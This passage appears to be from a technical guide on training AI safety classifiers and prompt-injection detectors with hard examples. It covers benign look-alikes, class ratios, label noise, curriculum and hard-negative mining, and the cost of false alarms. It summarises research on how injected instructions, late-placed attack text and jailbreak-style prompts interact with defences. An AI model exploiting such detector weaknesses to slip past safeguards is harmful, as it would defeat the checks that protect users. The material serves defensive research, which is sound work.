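When the training data included the benign look-alikes, using the hardest half of the harmful prompts instead of a random half reduced successful attacks but increased over-refusal. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate was 5.1% with the hardest half and 7.9% with the random half, and the refusal rates were 49.0% and 30.0%. The 3B model showed the same pattern, with attack success rates of 3.4% and 6.8% and refusal rates of 66.2% and 52.4%, again with the hardest half first.

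The better choice depends on the traffic. Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts that look like jailbreaks, and 100 of them are harmful. At the 8B model's rates, training on the hardest half would let about 5 attacks succeed and cause 441 refusals of harmless requests. Training on the random half would let about 8 succeed and cause 270 refusals. Each additional attack prevented would therefore come with about 60 more refusals of harmless requests, which may be worth it when the attacks seek help with weapons but surely isn't when they seek insults.

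Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes easier attacks, teaches the model to discriminate more finely. A simpler possibility is that equal numbers of the hardest harmful prompts and benign look-alikes don't influence the model equally. An example's pull on a classifier's score equals the classifier's error on that example, and language models learn from each word of an answer in much the same way. The hardest prompts pull strongly toward refusal because the model was least inclined to refuse them. The look-alikes pull weakly the other way because the model already answered more than 80% of them. Replacing the hardest prompts with average ones would therefore bring the two influences closer to equal. This would also explain why the choice of half mattered so little without look-alikes, when nothing pulled the other way. Nobody has tested either explanation, and the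 hardest half was also sorted by difficulty, which may have had its own effect.

The direction of these results should also hold for safety classifiers, because one-sided training data skews a model regardless of what it outputs. The percentages may differ, because a developer can adjust a classifier's threshold after training, while a chat model that has learned to refuse has no such control.

### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

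Prompt-injection detectors provide more direct evidence because they are separate classifiers. Words like "ignore" are common both in injected instructions and in harmless text, such as a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test of this weakness. They first identified words that occur more often in attacks than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts, with equal numbers containing one, two and three of these words. Li and Liu checked every prompt by hand.

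Three open detectors flagged 94% to 99% of the NotInject prompts. They also flagged about two-thirds or more of ordinary benign prompts, so trigger words caused only some of their false positives. A better open detector, from ProtectAI, flagged 43% of the NotInject prompts but only 14% of the ordinary ones.

Li and Liu then trained their own detector on about four times as many benign prompts as attacks (roughly 60,000 and 15,000), but it still flagged 24.8% of the prompts in NotInject. Even when most of a training set is benign, most of the prompts that contain a particular word can be harmful.

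Adding 435 attacks written by GPT-4o-mini, in document formats that were rare in the training data, such as spreadsheets, raised detection from 70.2% to 76.0% but also raised false alarms on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. The new attacks made up only 0.6% of the data. False alarms on ordinary benign prompts fell slightly, so a developer who measured false alarms only on those prompts would have seen both detection and false alarms improve.

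To repair the trained detector, the developers first run it on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word it flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then writes harmless prompts that use the flagged words, and the developers retrain the detector from scratch with these prompts added to the training data.

| Harmless prompts written for the repair | False alarms on NotInject | Missed attacks | False alarms on ordinary benign prompts |
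|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 24.1% | 18.6% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 19.5% | 17.8% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 22.6% | 14.3% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 28.9% | 14.0% |

With 500 or 1,000 prompts, the detector made fewer errors of every kind than it had with none. With 2,000, it raised even fewer false alarms but missed more attacks than before the repair. Retraining from scratch was important, because training the existing detector further on the same prompts reduced false alarms on NotInject only from 35.7% to 31.9%.

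These results probably overstate how well the repair works. The same model wrote both the repair prompts and NotInject, following the same instructions, so the detector was trained on examples similar in style to the test. On a set of benign look-alikes from another source, false alarms fell by only about a quarter, from 12.1% to 8.9%, compared with almost two-thirds on NotInject. Li and Liu also used their test results to pick 1,000 as the best number. The published version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renames the detector and reports a similar lead over earlier detectors.

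Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, likewise reduced both missed attacks and false alarms by training a detector on examples generated to fit an application's context. Their largest gains were on their own datasets, which again come from the same source as the training data.

### Other cues that separate the classes

The position of text in a prompt can be a one-sided surface cue, just as a single word can. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. In the training data for such defences, the attack often comes late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions into one prompt to test whether the models had learned to distrust later text. A Llama-3 model with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. Without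 the defence, it refused 4% of those placed second.

They also took the trigger words out of the 113 NotInject prompts that had three each and ran five separate detectors on both versions. False alarms fell from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI's detector and from 11.5% to 1.7% for Meta's PromptGuard 2. But they fell only from 58.5% to 47.7% for LakeraGuard, a commercial service, and from 87.6% to 86.7% for a detector from Deepset. Li and colleagues take this as proof that surface words drive the false alarms. That holds for some of the detectors, while others evidently react to something else in the prompts. (LakeraGuard had flagged only about 20% of these prompts in Li and Liu's test, so its makers may have changed it in between.)

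As a remedy, the researchers propose adding harmless examples that share the surface form of attacks, but they didn't test this. Paired counterfactuals would have the right balance automatically, because each harmful prompt comes with a benign one of the same form.

### Changing the overall share of attacks

A developer could also try to reduce overblocking by training on fewer attacks. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues tried this with detectors for instructions hidden in documents. Their standard training set was 60% attacks. Detectors trained on documents from one question-answering collection flagged at most 0.22% of clean documents from the same collection. They flagged between 0.44% and 27.33% of clean documents from a different collection, depending on the detector and the collection.

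Lowering the share of attacks reduced these false alarms but reduced detection by more. For a detector built on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, lowering the share from 20% to 10% even increased the false alarms.

This works so badly because removing attacks at random lowers the rate a by the same factor for every kind of prompt. Under the log-odds formula, all scores then drop by the same amount, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. The detector learns nothing new about how an unfamiliar clean document differs from an attack.

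### Whether look-alikes repair the damage

Two studies from 2026 added benign look-alikes to the training data of prompt-injection detectors. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a simple detector on two collections of attacks, LLMail-Inject and BIPIA. It wrongly flagged 65.2% of the prompts in NotInject, a set of benign look-alikes. When they added NotInject prompts to the training data, that figure fell to 0.6%, and the detector's F1 on BIPIA fell from 0.770 to 0.730. They don't say whether they kept the NotInject prompts used in this test out of training, so the detector may have memorized them.

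They did keep the training and test prompts apart when they tested their full system, which combines the detector with other checks, such as whether an action matches what the user asked for. They set a strict threshold to keep false alarms on NotInject low. With a third of NotInject in the training data, the system flagged none of 113 held-out prompts and had an average F1 of 0.451 over five benchmarks. Without any NotInject prompts in training, it flagged 6 of the 113 and its F1 was 0.038. The threshold kept false alarms fairly low in both cases, but without these look-alikes in training, it did so by letting nearly all the attacks through.

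The look-alikes repaired the damage on held-out prompts of the same kind, but only with the strict threshold. A version with a looser threshold, chosen for the best F1, flagged 27.7% of NotInject even though it had trained on prompts from the same set. It also caught every attack in a collection from NVIDIA, while the strict version caught 2.3%. Hashmi and colleagues therefore had to choose between overblocking and missing almost all attacks of an unfamiliar kind.

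*PIDS-Bench* found much less improvement on prompts from outside sources. Its 419 added benign prompts resembled the curated test prompts, which people had written by following guidelines. The outside prompts came from public collections of conversations and instructions, filtered for subjects such as security and system prompts.

| Detector | Test prompts | False alarms before | False alarms after |
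|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Curated | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Curated | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | From public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

These are averages over five training runs, and DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts is small enough to be chance. Adding 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference to false alarms on the public prompts. A higher threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, because before the repair DeBERTa gave about a third of all the benign test prompts a score of at least 0.9.

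The original training set was 53% attacks and 47% benign overall, but particular styles were imbalanced, as with Li and Liu's detector. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts phrased as explicit instructions, such as a request to play a character, and 25% of the other public prompts. The 419 added prompts raised b, the rate at which benign prompts enter the training set, only for similar prompts.

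Across the three collections of public prompts, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate was 37.0% on LMSYS, 18.3% on OpenAssistant and 4.7% on Dolly. The training data already included paraphrased benign prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but nothing from LMSYS. This pattern fits the idea that benign examples help most with text from the same source, although the collections also differ in other ways. The obvious next experiment, which *PIDS-Bench* does not run, is to add look-alikes from real conversations to the training data.

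### Choosing the ratio

The ratio of harmful to benign examples has to be right within each style. The developer should therefore group the hard examples by features a classifier could use as cues, such as topic, typical words, format, length and language, and count the harmful and benign examples in each group. Any group that comes almost entirely from one class needs attention, regardless of the overall ratio.

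The log-odds formula also shows what a given ratio implies. Blocking a prompt makes sense if its chance of being harmful times the cost of a miss is greater than its chance of being benign times the cost of a false alarm. If a miss is k times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should block whenever the odds of harm are above 1 to k. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 does this for a given style if

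odds of harm in training = k × odds of harm in use.

In the example at the start, the odds were 9 to 1 in training and 1 to 9 in use, so k is 81. The developer has unintentionally built a classifier that counts one missed harmful prompt as much as 81 false alarms. Training on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts would reduce k to 9, and training on nine benign prompts for every harmful one would reduce it to 1.

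To use the formula, the developer needs to know how often prompts of that style are harmful in real traffic. Reading 200 of them gives a usable estimate. If 20 are harmful, the true rate is probably between 6% and 15%.

A high k may be justified for weapons or biology, but it is better to apply it through the threshold than through the training data. A developer can set a different threshold for each policy category and change it in minutes. Changing the ratio in the training data requires retraining, and because the effect varies by style, it is hard to tell how much caution the classifier has learned.

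A reasonable starting point is one benign hard example for every harmful one in each style. If half the training examples in every style are harmful, style alone is no evidence of harm, and the classifier has to use something else in the prompt to reduce its errors. Published mixtures are not far from this ratio. HaloGuard's training data have about 1.4 benign prompts that are close to a harm for every harmful prompt, and SingGuard-NSFA caps hard negatives at one per harmful example.

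But equal numbers don't guarantee equal influence, as the results of Gupta and colleagues suggest, so the developer should try several ratios. The simplest way is to keep the harmful examples fixed and train with half as many benign look-alikes, the same number, twice as many and four times as many. Judging by Li and Liu's figures, adding look-alikes may reduce both kinds of error at first, but beyond some point it reduces false alarms only by increasing misses. The developer should decide beforehand how many misses are acceptable and pick the ratio with the fewest false alarms within that limit. The developer should make this choice using data separate from the final test, and at least some of that data should come from real users, because look-alikes from the generator that wrote the training examples would make almost any repair look successful.

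### Why ordinary benign data are no substitute

Balancing harmful hard examples requires benign prompts in the same style, which are far harder to collect than ordinary benign prompts. Suppose the training set has 900 harmful and 100 benign prompts in the fictional style. Adding 10,000 recipe requests and spelling questions makes the set overwhelmingly benign, but 90% of the prompts in the fictional style are still harmful. The style even becomes a stronger cue for harm, because most prompts without it are now benign. Adding 800 benign prompts in the fictional style would lower the harmful share within that style to 50%, and adding 8,000 instead would lower it to the 10% found in use.

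Easy prompts also change the classifier only slightly during training, mostly by raising or lowering its scores overall, which helps about as much as moving the threshold.

The experiments are consistent with this argument but don't settle it. Li and Liu's detector flagged a quarter of NotInject even though it was trained on four benign prompts for every attack. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B model on ordinary benign prompts alone, it refused more look-alikes than before and also became less safe, giving harmful answers to 6.8% of a set of plainly harmful requests, up from 1.1%. They didn't train any model on hard harmful prompts mixed with ordinary benign ones. Developers would most want that comparison, and it would need only one more training set.

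Ordinary benign prompts still belong in the training data. Even when the data included look-alikes, the 8B model refused 14% to 17% of ordinary benign prompts, up from 4.5% originally, and including examples of them in training might lower that rate. The best source of look-alikes is probably the product's own traffic. Requests that the classifier blocked but a reviewer found harmless are in real users' words and in the styles that the classifier overblocks.

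## Choosing the order and weight of hard examples in training

After checking and balancing a set of hard examples, a developer still has to decide how much weight each one gets and when it appears in training. The default is uniform sampling, which shuffles the whole training set and gives every example the same weight. Other procedures start with the easy examples, train only on the hardest ones, or multiply each example's loss by a weight that grows with its difficulty. Most of these procedures come from image recognition, where they have had mixed results, and they differ greatly in how they handle wrong labels.

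### What each rule does with a wrong label

Training on the hardest examples dates back to at least the mid-1990s, when Sung and Poggio trained a face detector, added its false alarms to the training data and trained it again. Developers mine hard negatives in essentially the same way today. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) built the search into training. At every step, the object detector computes the loss on about 4,000 regions from two photographs and trains on only the 128 or so with the highest loss. This raised the average precision of one network by 2.4 points over an earlier rule of thumb for picking regions. The procedure also skips regions that overlap heavily with one already picked, so that a single mistake doesn't fill the batch. A safety developer would likewise have to skip jailbreaks built from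 the same template as one already picked.

Focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, keeps every example but shrinks the easy ones. Write p_t for the probability that the classifier gives to the assigned label. The loss is

FL = −(1 − p_t)^γ log p_t.

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy, and Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2. An example with a p_t of 0.9 then has a hundredth of its usual loss, while a misclassified example keeps at least a quarter. Differentiating with respect to the raw score gives a pull of

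(1 − p_t)^γ × [1 − p_t − γ p_t ln p_t].

For two benign prompts scored at 0.95 and 0.05, this raises the ratio of their pulls from 19 to about 3,000.

Curriculum learning starts with easy examples and adds harder ones as training proceeds. The developer ranks the examples once, usually by their loss under an already trained model. Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed in 2010, uses the current model's losses instead. It trains only on examples whose loss is below a cutoff λ, and raises λ over time.

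Suppose a harmful request is mislabeled as benign, and the classifier correctly scores it at 0.95. The table compares its influence on training with that of an easy benign prompt scored at 0.05.

| Procedure | Pull of the easy prompt | Pull of the mislabelled request |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Hardest examples only | 0 | 0.95 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.0004 | 1.13 |
| Easy to hard or self-paced, early on | 0.05 | 0 |

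Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to large errors in case they are outliers. This makes sense for object detection, where a detector may process 1,000 or more background regions for every object, and the easy ones can outweigh everything else in the loss. Raw user traffic has the same problem, but a preselected set of hard examples doesn't.

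The zero in the last row also has a drawback. A harmless question that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.95 has the same loss as the mislabelled request, 3.0, so self-paced learning leaves out both until λ rises above 3.0, then trains on both.

### How the hardest negatives can collapse a model

The best-known failure of hardest-first training comes from face recognition. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph of a face into a point (an embedding), so that photographs of the same person lie close together. Each training case is a triplet: an anchor photograph, a positive of the same person and a negative of someone else. If d_p is the squared distance from the anchor to the positive and d_n the squared distance to the negative, the triplet loss is

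L = max(0, d_p − d_n + α).

The triplet loss is zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin α, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. Most random triplets soon meet this condition and stop contributing to training, so the network needs hard triplets to keep learning. But picking the hardest negatives early in training could make the network map every photograph to the same point.

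For example, suppose the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor, the hardest negative is at 0.3, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the network maps every face to one point, both distances are zero and the loss for every triplet is 0 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. This is half the original loss, but the network can no longer tell people apart.

The network also can't easily leave this state. The gradient of the loss with respect to the negative's embedding is 2(f_a − f_n), where f_a and f_n are the embeddings of the anchor and the negative, so the gradient is zero when the two coincide. The gradients on the anchor and the positive vanish too.

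Schroff and colleagues instead used "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin. In the example, these lie between 0.5 and 0.7. A negative at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1, and collapsing would double it to 0.2. Collapse raises the loss for every semi-hard triplet, because that loss is always below α. When the negative is closer than the positive, the loss is above α, so collapse lowers it.

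The hardest negative is usually more extreme when it is chosen from more candidates. *FaceNet* used batches of around 1,800 photographs. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) contrasts this with the batches of 72 used by Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, who found that the hardest negatives clearly gave the best results, without any collapse.

Wrong labels favour collapse. The same paper cites a proof by Levi and colleagues that collapse minimises the triplet loss when labels are random. With random labels, positives and negatives are equally far from the anchor on average, so d_p − d_n + α averages α. The loss replaces negative values with zero, which can't lower that average, so no arrangement of the points can have an average loss below α. Collapse gives a loss of exactly α. Schroff and colleagues also worried that if they picked the hardest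 cases from the whole training set, mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate.

### Xuan and colleagues' explanation

*Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) traces the collapse to two problems in how the network learns. The paper mainly studies a version of the triplet loss that has the same form as the retrieval loss described earlier when there is only one negative.

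The hardest negatives, those closest to the anchor, move the least in training, although they should move the most. This happens because the network rescales every embedding to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere. The gradient pushes a negative in the direction opposite to the anchor. When the two are far apart, most of that push moves the negative along the surface, but when they are close, it points almost straight into the sphere and rescaling cancels it. At an angle of 60° between them, 87% of the push acts along the surface, but at 10° only 17% does.

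The other problem is that training moves the points only by changing the network's weights, which moves similar photographs in similar ways. If the anchor and the negative are almost in the same place, pulling the anchor toward the positive drags the negative along. Xuan and colleagues call this entanglement. In their simulations, it can outweigh the push that should separate the negative from the anchor, so that all three points end up together.

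Their fix is to drop the pull toward the positive whenever the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, and only push the negative away. On Hotels-50K, where the task is to recognize a hotel from a photograph of a room, the top result was right for 29.2% of queries, compared with 18.8% when training with semi-hard negatives. On four other datasets, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points. Hotels-50K had the most to gain because it had by far the most hard triplets left late in training.

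### What carries over to a safety classifier

A classifier trained with cross-entropy can't get stuck in quite the same way. When it collapses, it gives every prompt a score of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Hardest-first training does favor this collapse. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of only 0.2 on every example in the batch, the loss is 1.61, and scoring everything 0.5 cuts it by more than half. But at that point the gradient on each prompt's logit still has a magnitude of 0.5, so training keeps pushing the scores of harmful prompts up and those of benign prompts down. If the classifier can detect any difference between the two kinds, it will start to separate them.

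Wrong labels can remove that way out. If half the selected harmful prompts and half the selected benign ones are mislabeled, the correct and wrong labels push the score equally in opposite directions, and 0.5 is the best answer. Hardest-first selection can produce such a batch even when few labels in the training set are wrong, for the same reason that mining does.

Entanglement also affects classifiers, because it comes from shared weights. A harmful prompt and its benign counterpart are close in the classifier's representation, so raising one's score tends to raise the other's. Rescaling embeddings to unit length before comparing them causes the lost-gradient problem, so it affects most retrievers but not most classifiers, which don't rescale.

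In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) describe a text classifier that failed to learn from hard examples alone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the model must work out which of two people or things a blank refers to. When they kept only the 17% of examples on which the model's predictions had varied most, it did no better than chance, even after several restarts. It did learn from a random 17%. Replacing a tenth of the hard examples with easy ones fixed the problem, and the model then did better than with the random sample. Large models sometimes fail on small training sets for other reasons, but the model's success with a random sample of the same size suggests that the lack of easy examples caused the failure.

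### When the order matters

Curriculum learning became popular after Bengio and colleagues found in a 2009 paper that training on easy examples first worked better than training on hard examples first. Later results were mixed, and some studies found that starting with hard examples worked as well or better.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether the order of training examples matters. They ranked the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by how reliably a model classified each one when it wasn't in the training data. They then tried 180 schedules for adding images to the training set, each in three orders: easy first, hard first and random. With a normal amount of training, no order was significantly better than plain shuffling. On CIFAR-10, a random order had the best average accuracy.

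The study compared the best of 180 schedules with the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs, because the best of that many schedules will beat an average ordinary run by luck alone. A safety developer who tries ten weighting schemes and keeps the best should compare it with the best of ten runs with plain shuffling.

Easy-first training did help when Wu and colleagues cut training to a tenth of its length or less, and it helped by a wide margin when they gave 20% to 80% of the images random labels. Hard-first training helped in neither case. When 20% or 60% of the labels were random, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. The benefit there came from leaving those images out, and the order of the rest hardly mattered.

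*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) similarly concludes from theory that a curriculum speeds up learning but has little effect on final performance. Guard models often train for only one to three passes over the data, so they may be closer to Wu and colleagues' short runs. They also start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned most of what it could learn from the easy examples.

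### Telling hard examples from wrong labels

If the benefit comes from leaving out bad data, a developer needs a way to recognize it, and a high loss is not enough. Swayamdipta and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's label after every epoch. They called the average of these probabilities confidence and their standard deviation variability. Examples with high confidence are easy, and those with high variability are ambiguous, at least for the model. Those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", because the probability of the label stays low throughout training.

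Many of the hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels. The researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, retrained the model, and fitted a simple rule that used confidence to spot the flipped ones. On the original data, the rule flagged only 31 examples in WinoGrande, but 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), which measures difficulty differently, also found that hard-to-learn examples are often mislabelled.

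The ambiguous examples were the most useful for training. A model trained on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored 87.6% on a separate test set, compared with 86.0% for one trained on all the data and 83.9% for one trained on the highest-confidence third. Training on the hard-to-learn third worked almost as well for WinoGrande (87.2%), which has few wrong labels. For SNLI, which has more wrong labels, the resulting model scored 1.5 points lower than one trained on the ambiguous third.

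This method finds labels that the model never learns to predict, so it works best on scattered errors. Consistent mistakes look like easy examples once the classifier has learned them, as with the word-list labels in the Hausa news data.

A method called RHO-LOSS makes the distinction during training. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, first train a small model on held-out data, meaning examples that the main model won't train on. They then score each training example by

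current model's loss − held-out model's loss.

At each step, they draw a large random batch and train on the tenth of it with the highest scores. Suppose three prompts all have benign labels:

| Prompt | Current model's loss | Held-out model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe request | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| A harmless question that sets off a false alarm | 3.00 | 0.51 | 2.49 |
| A request for a hit man, mislabelled | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

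Selecting examples by loss alone can't separate hard examples with correct labels from randomly mislabeled ones. RHO-LOSS can, because other data helps to predict a correct label but not a random mistake.

Mindermann and colleagues compared the two methods with uniform sampling on several datasets. These included SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In some runs they also replaced 10% of the labels at random.

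| Dataset | Highest loss | Uniform | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| SST-2 | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| CoLA | 78% | 76% | 80% |

Training on the examples with the highest loss beat uniform sampling on clean CIFAR-10 and on CoLA. But when 10% of the labels were wrong, it went from 3 points better than uniform sampling to 57 points worse, and most of the examples it selected were mislabeled. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) also found in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* that such methods do worse on noisy or corrupted data.

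RHO-LOSS has two weaknesses that matter more for safety classifiers than for classifying photographs. If the held-out data contains the same systematic labelling mistakes as the training data, the held-out model predicts the wrong labels well, so mislabelled examples get high scores and training favours them. The method also can't tell a new kind of attack that is missing from the held-out data from a mislabelled example, because the held-out model and the model being trained both get it wrong. A safety developer may care most about such outliers, but Mindermann and colleagues count passing over them as an advantage because they are rare in the test data.

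It also takes extra computing, which *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists as training the held-out model, running it once over all the training data, and running the main model on every candidate at each step. This is negligible for a set of a few thousand hard examples.

### When the hardest examples help most

Some recent work on language models supports training on the hardest examples. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on reasoning tasks with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. To measure difficulty, they had each model attempt every problem several times before training. They then trained it on only the easiest, middle or hardest tenth of the problems, or on a random tenth.

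On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 34.2 points, compared with 29.5 for a random tenth and 3.5 for the easiest tenth. The hardest tenth also worked best for the other models tested, though for Phi-4 its lead over a random tenth was only about one point. On a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, a tenth of the training data was only 12 problems, so those results are less reliable.

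The training method compares each answer with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, only 3.7% of training steps with the easiest problems had a mix of right and wrong answers, compared with 34.1% with the hardest.

GRPO also gives some protection against wrong labels when the answers are numbers. If the answer key is wrong, the model will almost never produce the same wrong number, so every answer in the group fails and the problem has no effect. This protection is much weaker for a guard model because it has only two possible verdicts. If the model picks the wrong label 5% of the time and writes eight answers per group, about a third of the groups will contain at least one answer with that label, and training will reinforce those answers.

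Studies disagree on whether harder examples are better. Pikus and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Sun and colleagues that selects problems of moderate difficulty and repeats the selection as training proceeds. In Gupta and colleagues' refusal training, using the hardest half of the prompts stopped more attacks than using a random half but caused more over-refusal. The case for the hardest examples is strongest where a program can check the answers, so it is weaker for safety labels, which depend on judgement.

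### Hard examples in guard models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a separate training stage for hard examples in *GuardReasoner*, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. They first fine-tuned it on about 127,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Next, they had the model judge each training example several times and counted an example as hard if the model was right only some of the time. For each hard example, they paired a right answer with a wrong one and trained the model to prefer the right one.

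The stage is gentler than hardest-first training. It drops examples that a model always gets wrong, which are probably the most likely to have wrong labels. The weights depend on how many of the verdicts were wrong, but they only range from 0.8 to 1.2, so no example counts more than 1.5 times as much as another. Liu and colleagues also kept the ordinary fine-tuning loss in the mixture, with a weight of 2, to reduce what they call "model collapse".

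| Model size | Average F1 before the hard stage | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.01 | 81.98 | 0.97 |
| 3B | 81.94 | 82.61 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 83.34 | 84.04 | 0.70 |

The averages cover three tasks: spotting harmful prompts, spotting harmful responses, and telling whether a response is a refusal. The 1B model's gain came mostly from refusal detection, where F1 rose by 3 points. Its F1 fell from 78.57 to 77.18 on spotting harmful prompts, the most important task for a classifier that screens requests. The larger models improved slightly on that task.

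It isn't clear that the hard examples improved even the average. The second stage also adds training and changes the loss, and Liu and colleagues didn't run it with equal weights. Na trained a model on the same data without the hard stage and got an average F1 of 81.93, 0.12 below the 82.05 that the released 1B GuardReasoner scored in the same evaluation. That difference is well within the variation between Na's training runs. Training LeanGuard for longer raised its score from 82.90 to 83.37, so extra training alone can add about half a point.

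Reducing the weight of hard examples can also hurt performance. When Na trained LeanGuard with generalized cross-entropy, a loss that limits the influence of large errors, its F1 was about one point lower than with the ordinary loss.

Wrong labels may limit what any stage of training on hard examples can achieve with these data. Liu and colleagues had three people relabel benchmark cases that GuardReasoner got wrong. With the corrected labels, the 8B model's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. The new figure is too high, because the reviewers saw the model's explanations and checked only its errors. But if at least half of those corrections are right, and the training data is no cleaner than the benchmarks, many of the guard's hardest training examples are mislabelled.

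### A worked choice with one wrong label in five

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate examples and 200 of them have wrong labels. The current classifier divides them as follows.

| Examples | Number | Probability given to the assigned label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, easy | 500 | 0.9 |
| Correct label, classifier unsure | 200 | 0.3 |
| Correct label, classifier confidently wrong | 100 | 0.1 |
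| Wrong label, classifier disagrees with it | 150 | 0.1 |
| Wrong label, classifier agrees with it | 50 | 0.9 |

The developer can add up the pulls in each group to see which groups most affect the first step of training. Under uniform sampling, for example, the 150 wrong labels that the classifier disagrees with contribute 150 × 0.9 = 135 of the total of 420. The last row of the next table assumes that a reviewer reads the 250 examples with the highest loss and judges 90% of them correctly.

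| Choice | Pull from wrong labels | Pull from correctly labelled hard examples | Confident errors still in training, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 33% | 55% | 100 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 40% | 60% | 100 |
| Hardest 250 only | 60% | 40% | 100 |
| Self-paced, cutoff at a loss of 2 | 3% | 72% | 0 |
| Review the hardest 250, then uniform | 6% | 73% | 90 |

Reviewing is the best choice by a wide margin, and reading 250 prompts takes a few hours. The self-paced cutoff removes slightly more of the influence of wrong labels, but it also removes every case that the classifier gets confidently wrong, which are the errors the developer set out to fix. Focal loss and hardest-first training are both worse than doing nothing. In practice, the groups would overlap more, and the shares would change during training. Under uniform sampling, wrong labels would account for a growing share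 of the influence as the classifier learns the correctly labeled examples and its errors on them shrink.

If nobody can review the examples, the developer should leave out the 250 with the highest loss and accept that some false alarms will remain. If there are too many to read, a small model trained on a few thousand carefully labelled prompts can help sort them, as in RHO-LOSS. Examples whose assigned label matches the small model's prediction are probably hard but correctly labelled, so the reviewer can start with the others. Finding the 50 wrong labels that match the classifier's predictions still requires a judge model from another family or a person reading a random sample.

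After the review, the developer should mix the hard examples with ordinary easy ones and shuffle them together. Mild weights like GuardReasoner's, from 0.8 to 1.2, may be worth testing against equal weights on the same data. The published gains are under one point, so the comparison needs at least three training runs per weighting and separate counts of misses and false alarms.

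## Testing for damage before release

A retrained classifier can do better on a benchmark and worse in the product. Suppose a round of training on hard examples raises recall from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. Developers often sum up such a change with a single score:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

A new version of a classifier can have a higher F1 on a balanced benchmark and still raise far more false alarms in real use. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign cases. The old version catches 950 of the harmful cases and raises 5 false alarms, while the new one catches 990 and raises 20, so F1 goes up. If only 100 of every million real requests are harmful and the benchmark rates hold, the new version will catch about 4 more harmful requests per million but raise about 15,000 more false alarms.

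| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the benchmark | 0.972 | 0.985 |
| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Benign requests blocked, out of 999,900 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 0.5% |
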